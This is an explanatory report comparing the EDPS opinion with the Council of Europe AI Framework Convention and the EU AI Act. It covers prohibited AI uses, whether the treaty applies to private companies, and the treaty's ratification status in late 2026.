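The explanatory report sets out the case for a flexible treaty. The negotiators came from countries with very different legal systems, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Argentina as well as the members of the Council of Europe. They drafted the principles "at a high level of generality" so that governments could apply them as the technology changed. They also assumed that each government was best placed to regulate AI in its own circumstances. The Committee of Ministers had asked for an instrument focused on "general common principles", and the preamble allows for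 further instruments on specific issues. In directive (15) of its August 2022 draft, the European Commission had also asked for provisions that could accommodate future developments, and the EDPS did not object.

The EDPS accepted that national legal systems needed some flexibility, so the disagreement was about whether a general treaty could also contain a few firm prohibitions, as the zero draft did. The model it suggested was the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, together with its protocol prohibiting human cloning. The cloning ban is in a separate protocol, so the example partly supports keeping prohibitions out of the general treaty. States could also add AI red lines to the Framework Convention through a protocol, although it would bind only those that joined it.

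The EDPS's criticism of the lack of criteria and examples was stronger. The explanatory report is not binding, so a list of examples there would have guided governments without obliging them to ban anything. The case for flexibility therefore does not explain why the negotiators left such a list out.

### The bans in the AI Act

The EDPS's proposed bans fared better in EU law. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, during the CAI's last meeting, and the Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 at least partly covers five of the six kinds of system.

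| Ban the EDPS proposed | What Article 5 prohibits | What Article 5 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Public or private scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context | Scoring without those effects |
| Biometric identification in public spaces | Live identification for law enforcement | Three exceptions for victims, serious threats and suspects; identification from recordings; uses outside law enforcement |
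| Sorting people from biometrics | Inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting by gender; some law enforcement uses |
| Systems without proven scientific validity | Nothing specific | Polygraphs, which the Act classes as high-risk |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Predictions that also rely on other evidence |
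| Emotion recognition | Use in workplaces and education | Medical and safety uses in those settings; most uses elsewhere |

The AI Act comes closest to what the EDPS wanted on social scoring, since its ban now covers private companies. The two conditions in Article 5 are nearly the same as those in the zero draft's ban, but the Act's ban is not limited to access to essential services. The Act's ban on biometric identification is much narrower than the ban "in any context" that the EDPS sought. Other laws, including the GDPR, may still prohibit uses that Article 5 leaves out.

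EU countries can point to these prohibitions as existing measures under Article 16(4) of the Framework Convention, so the treaty gives them little reason to ban anything more. Outside the EU, people can rely only on their own government's assessment of whether a ban is needed.

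## Does the treaty cover private companies as the EDPS wanted?

The treaty covers private companies, but less firmly than it covers public authorities. Every Party must address the risks that companies' AI systems pose, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. The EDPS wanted the same approach for the public and private sectors.

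### What the opinion said about scope

The EDPS began its discussion of this question (paragraphs 23 to 25) by welcoming the proposed scope, which covered both public and private providers and users of AI systems. It did not need to ask for this, because the zero draft already covered companies and directive (14) called for rules on private entities.

The EDPS wrote that the treaty should take the same approach to public and private bodies "unless justified or required under EU primary or secondary law". It argued that equal treatment would make the risk-based approach more coherent. A face recognition system, for example, can pose similar risks whether a city council or a shopping centre operates it.

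The exception for EU law was potentially wide. In a footnote, the EDPS regretted that the AI Act proposal treated public and private bodies differently in its rules on manipulative AI, social scoring and biometric systems. But once the EU adopted the Act, it would become secondary law, so a negotiator could have used those differences to justify unequal treatment in the treaty.

The Commission expected the treaty to place extra duties on the public sector. In paragraph 25, the EDPS supported adding these to the general safeguards and said they should also apply to private entities "when providing public or essential services". Article 6 of the Council of Europe's zero draft extended the extra duties only to private entities acting on a public authority's behalf. Those duties included having a legal basis for the system, considering beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate,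 and training the staff who operate it. An electricity company can provide an essential service without acting for the government, so the EDPS's version would have covered more firms. The EDPS did not define "essential services".

None of the eleven numbered recommendations mentions private companies. The EDPS endorsed full coverage, and its one new request, on public and essential services, appears only in the body of the opinion.

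### How the scope clause changed

Article 4 of the zero draft required Parties to apply the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". By July 2023 this phrase had been removed. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it still covered companies. However, the CAI's chair had drafted this wording with the secretariat, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

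Governments already disagreed about companies by then. In June 2023 the news site Euractiv reported an American-led push to exclude them, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, set out three options:

- Option A kept the general scope and made no distinction between public and private bodies.
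- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For other private entities, each Party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C kept the general scope but set unequal duties. Parties would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for the public sector, but would only have to address the risks from private entities "progressively".

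While these options were under consideration, the EDPS moved from endorsing the coverage of private companies to demanding it. On 11 March 2024, it wrote that limiting the treaty to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf would contradict the objective set by the Committee of Ministers, which had asked the CAI for an instrument "of a transversal character". This argument is open to question, since "transversal" can simply mean cutting across sectors, and a treaty on governments' use of AI in policing, health and education would arguably do that too. In the same statement, the EDPS made the more practical argument that the treaty should ensure a level playing field for AI actors in Europe and beyond. Companies that compete across borders would not have one if the treaty's rules applied to them in some countries and not in others.

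The final text of the Council of Europe treaty is closest to Option B. Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to "apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in line with the treaty's object and purpose.

Each Party must also declare how it will meet this second obligation. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain almost all the substantive rules, including those on remedies and risk management. A Party makes the declaration when it signs or ratifies and may change it at any time. It cannot use the declaration to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

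The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that a Party choosing the second route must do more than acknowledge the risks, but does not necessarily need new legislation and can rely on administrative or voluntary measures. The negotiators expected these Parties to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but the treaty sets no deadline for this.

The treaty places some checks on this choice. A Party cannot use a reservation to avoid Article 3(1)(b), because the treaty allows reservations only for federal states. Each Party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public bodies and companies. The Conference of the Parties, where the member governments meet, can discuss the effects of a declaration and make recommendations, but it cannot overrule the declaration.

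The treaty partly meets the EDPS's request on public services. According to the explanatory report, Article 3(1)(a) covers companies that work under a contract with a public authority and "other private provision of public services". Every Party must apply the full rules to these companies, but it does not have to do so for a bank or an energy supplier that provides an essential service on its own account.

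### What falls outside the treaty for everyone

Whichever route a Party chooses, the treaty does not apply to companies' research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that civil society groups wanted clear obligations from the earliest research stage, but governments feared that prescriptive rules would stifle innovation. According to the explanatory report, once a company releases a system, the system should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design and development.

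The treaty also excludes national defence, and Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The national security exemption covers contractors as well as government agencies, since the explanatory report says it applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved. If a contractor also sells its national security system for ordinary policing, the treaty covers that use.

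The two main negotiators' positions on national security were the reverse of their positions on companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate from the EU's governments to include it, and the United States eventually agreed to leave it out.

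### Why some governments wanted a narrower scope

The United States led the opposition to binding rules for companies. Hoxtell's study, which draws on interviews about the negotiations, attributes this position mainly to domestic law. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could act only within existing law, and its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could therefore accept obligations for public authorities and their contractors, but said they could not sign a treaty that bound the private sector.

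Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The dispute led to a stalemate at the CAI's meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Israel threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

The governments debated two models. Under the American "opt-in" model, the treaty would cover companies only in countries that chose to include them. Under the "opt-out" model, which the EU supported, it would cover companies unless a country exempted them. Either model would have let a government leave companies out. The main difference was that the EU's model would have made the government do so openly, which was politically awkward for a human rights treaty. Even the EU's model therefore fell short of the uniform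 coverage that the EDPS, a member of the EU delegation, had endorsed.

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model prevailed, but that each Party must declare its choice, as the Commission had argued. This is broadly right, but it understates Article 3(1)(b), which requires every Party to address the risks from companies even if it doesn't opt in to the treaty's detailed rules for them.

Supporters of the compromise argued that a flexible treaty would attract more countries. The Commission, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text with few members. A weaker treaty also mattered less to them than to other supporters of strict rules, because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU regardless of the treaty. Differences between national legal systems, which were one reason for the treaty's general wording, were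 also a reason to let each country decide how to deal with companies.

Critics thought the compromise gave up too much. Civil society groups argued that most of the risks to human rights come from how private companies design and use AI. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned during the talks that the options under discussion would let states keep private companies "widely out of scope". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, welcomed the finished draft but recalled that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

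Companies themselves said little. Representatives of Meta, Microsoft and IBM, among others, took part, but private sector attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared. According to Hoxtell, American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, while companies based in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

The two sides disagreed about how valuable American membership would be if the treaty did not cover American companies. The concession did little harm if the treaty's main aim was to set standards for governments, since the full rules apply to public authorities in every Party. But if the aim was to protect people from the companies that build and sell most AI systems, the concession prevented the treaty from achieving much of what it could have.

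### A refused loan

The EDPS mentioned the case of an AI system that rates a loan applicant's creditworthiness. Suppose a private bank refuses the loan because of the score.

| | Zero draft | Party that applies the treaty to companies | Party that takes "other appropriate measures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When protection applies | The decision affects the applicant's rights or interests | Mostly when the system could affect, or does affect, human rights significantly | The Party decides |
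| Notice that AI was involved | Required | "Where appropriate and applicable" | Depends on the measures |
| Explanation | Where appropriate, in plain language, with enough information to challenge the decision | Enough information to contest the decision | Depends on the measures |
| Human review | A right | Not specified | Depends on the measures |
| Complaint | "Appropriate redress mechanisms" | To a competent authority | Depends on the measures |

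Under the zero draft, the bank would have had to tell the applicant about the system, and the applicant could have asked for a person to review the refusal. National law would have set the details. If lending counted as an essential service, the EDPS's proposal would also have required the bank to consider whether it needed the system.

In a Party that applies the treaty to companies, the applicant's case depends mainly on whether the system meets the treaty's threshold for significant effects. A suspicion that the system marks down applicants from one ethnic group would make a much stronger case than an ordinary refusal based on income.

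In a Party that takes other measures, the treaty does not specifically guarantee the applicant any of these things. The government might have a strong consumer credit law that provides all of them, or might rely on a voluntary code for banks. The government must still address the risks from credit scoring in some way, and its other human rights obligations still apply.

If the bank were running a government loan scheme under contract, it would be acting on a public authority's behalf, so the full treaty rules would apply whichever declaration the Party had made. Two customers of the same bank could therefore have different protection, depending on which loan they applied for.

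The applicant probably could not rely on the treaty directly against the bank in any of these cases. The EDPS understood in March 2024 that the draft would not be directly applicable in the countries that joined, so people would depend on the national laws and measures that implemented it.

### The EU's declaration and the AI Act

The EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024 on behalf of its 27 member states. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude it (COM(2025) 265). The proposal included a draft declaration under the treaty's Article 3(1)(b) that relied on the AI Act to cover private companies.

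When the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. This is formally the stricter of the two routes, but how well it protects people against companies depends on what the Act and those other laws contain. The Act places few duties on systems outside its higher-risk categories, so the declaration adds little for people affected by those systems.

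The declaration also covers only companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. It does not mention systems that a company develops in the EU solely for use elsewhere.

Most systems that rate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk under the AI Act. The main requirements for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026, after the Commission had drafted the declaration, the EU postponed the requirements to December 2027. This does not affect the declaration's wording, which refers to the Act as a whole and mentions no dates.

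If the treaty entered into force early in 2027, the delay would still leave the EU with treaty obligations concerning companies for several months before some of the rules it relies on to meet them applied. During that time, a loan applicant in the EU would depend mostly on other laws, such as the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and, where it allows them, generally lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU's first report would not be due until two years after it became a Party, by which time the postponed rules should apply.

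### The treaty's status in late 2026

The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

It was the first to do so, and on 23 October 2026 it was still the only one. The Dutch government's treaty database then listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe treaty: the EU, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five countries from other regions (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Albania signed most recently, in June.

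The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. Only one party had ratified it by late October, so it could not take effect before February 2027.

Only two other signatories had made declarations about companies. Norway declared in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Unlike the EU's later declaration, Norway's did not tie this to any particular law. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", but did not say what they would be.

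The compromise on companies persuaded governments to sign, including all five that had reportedly threatened to stay out. None of the five had ratified the treaty by 23 October 2026, so none was yet bound by its obligations. They had also made no declarations about companies, which they do not have to do until they ratify. Since the United States signed, the Trump administration has rescinded the executive order on which the American negotiating position was partly based.
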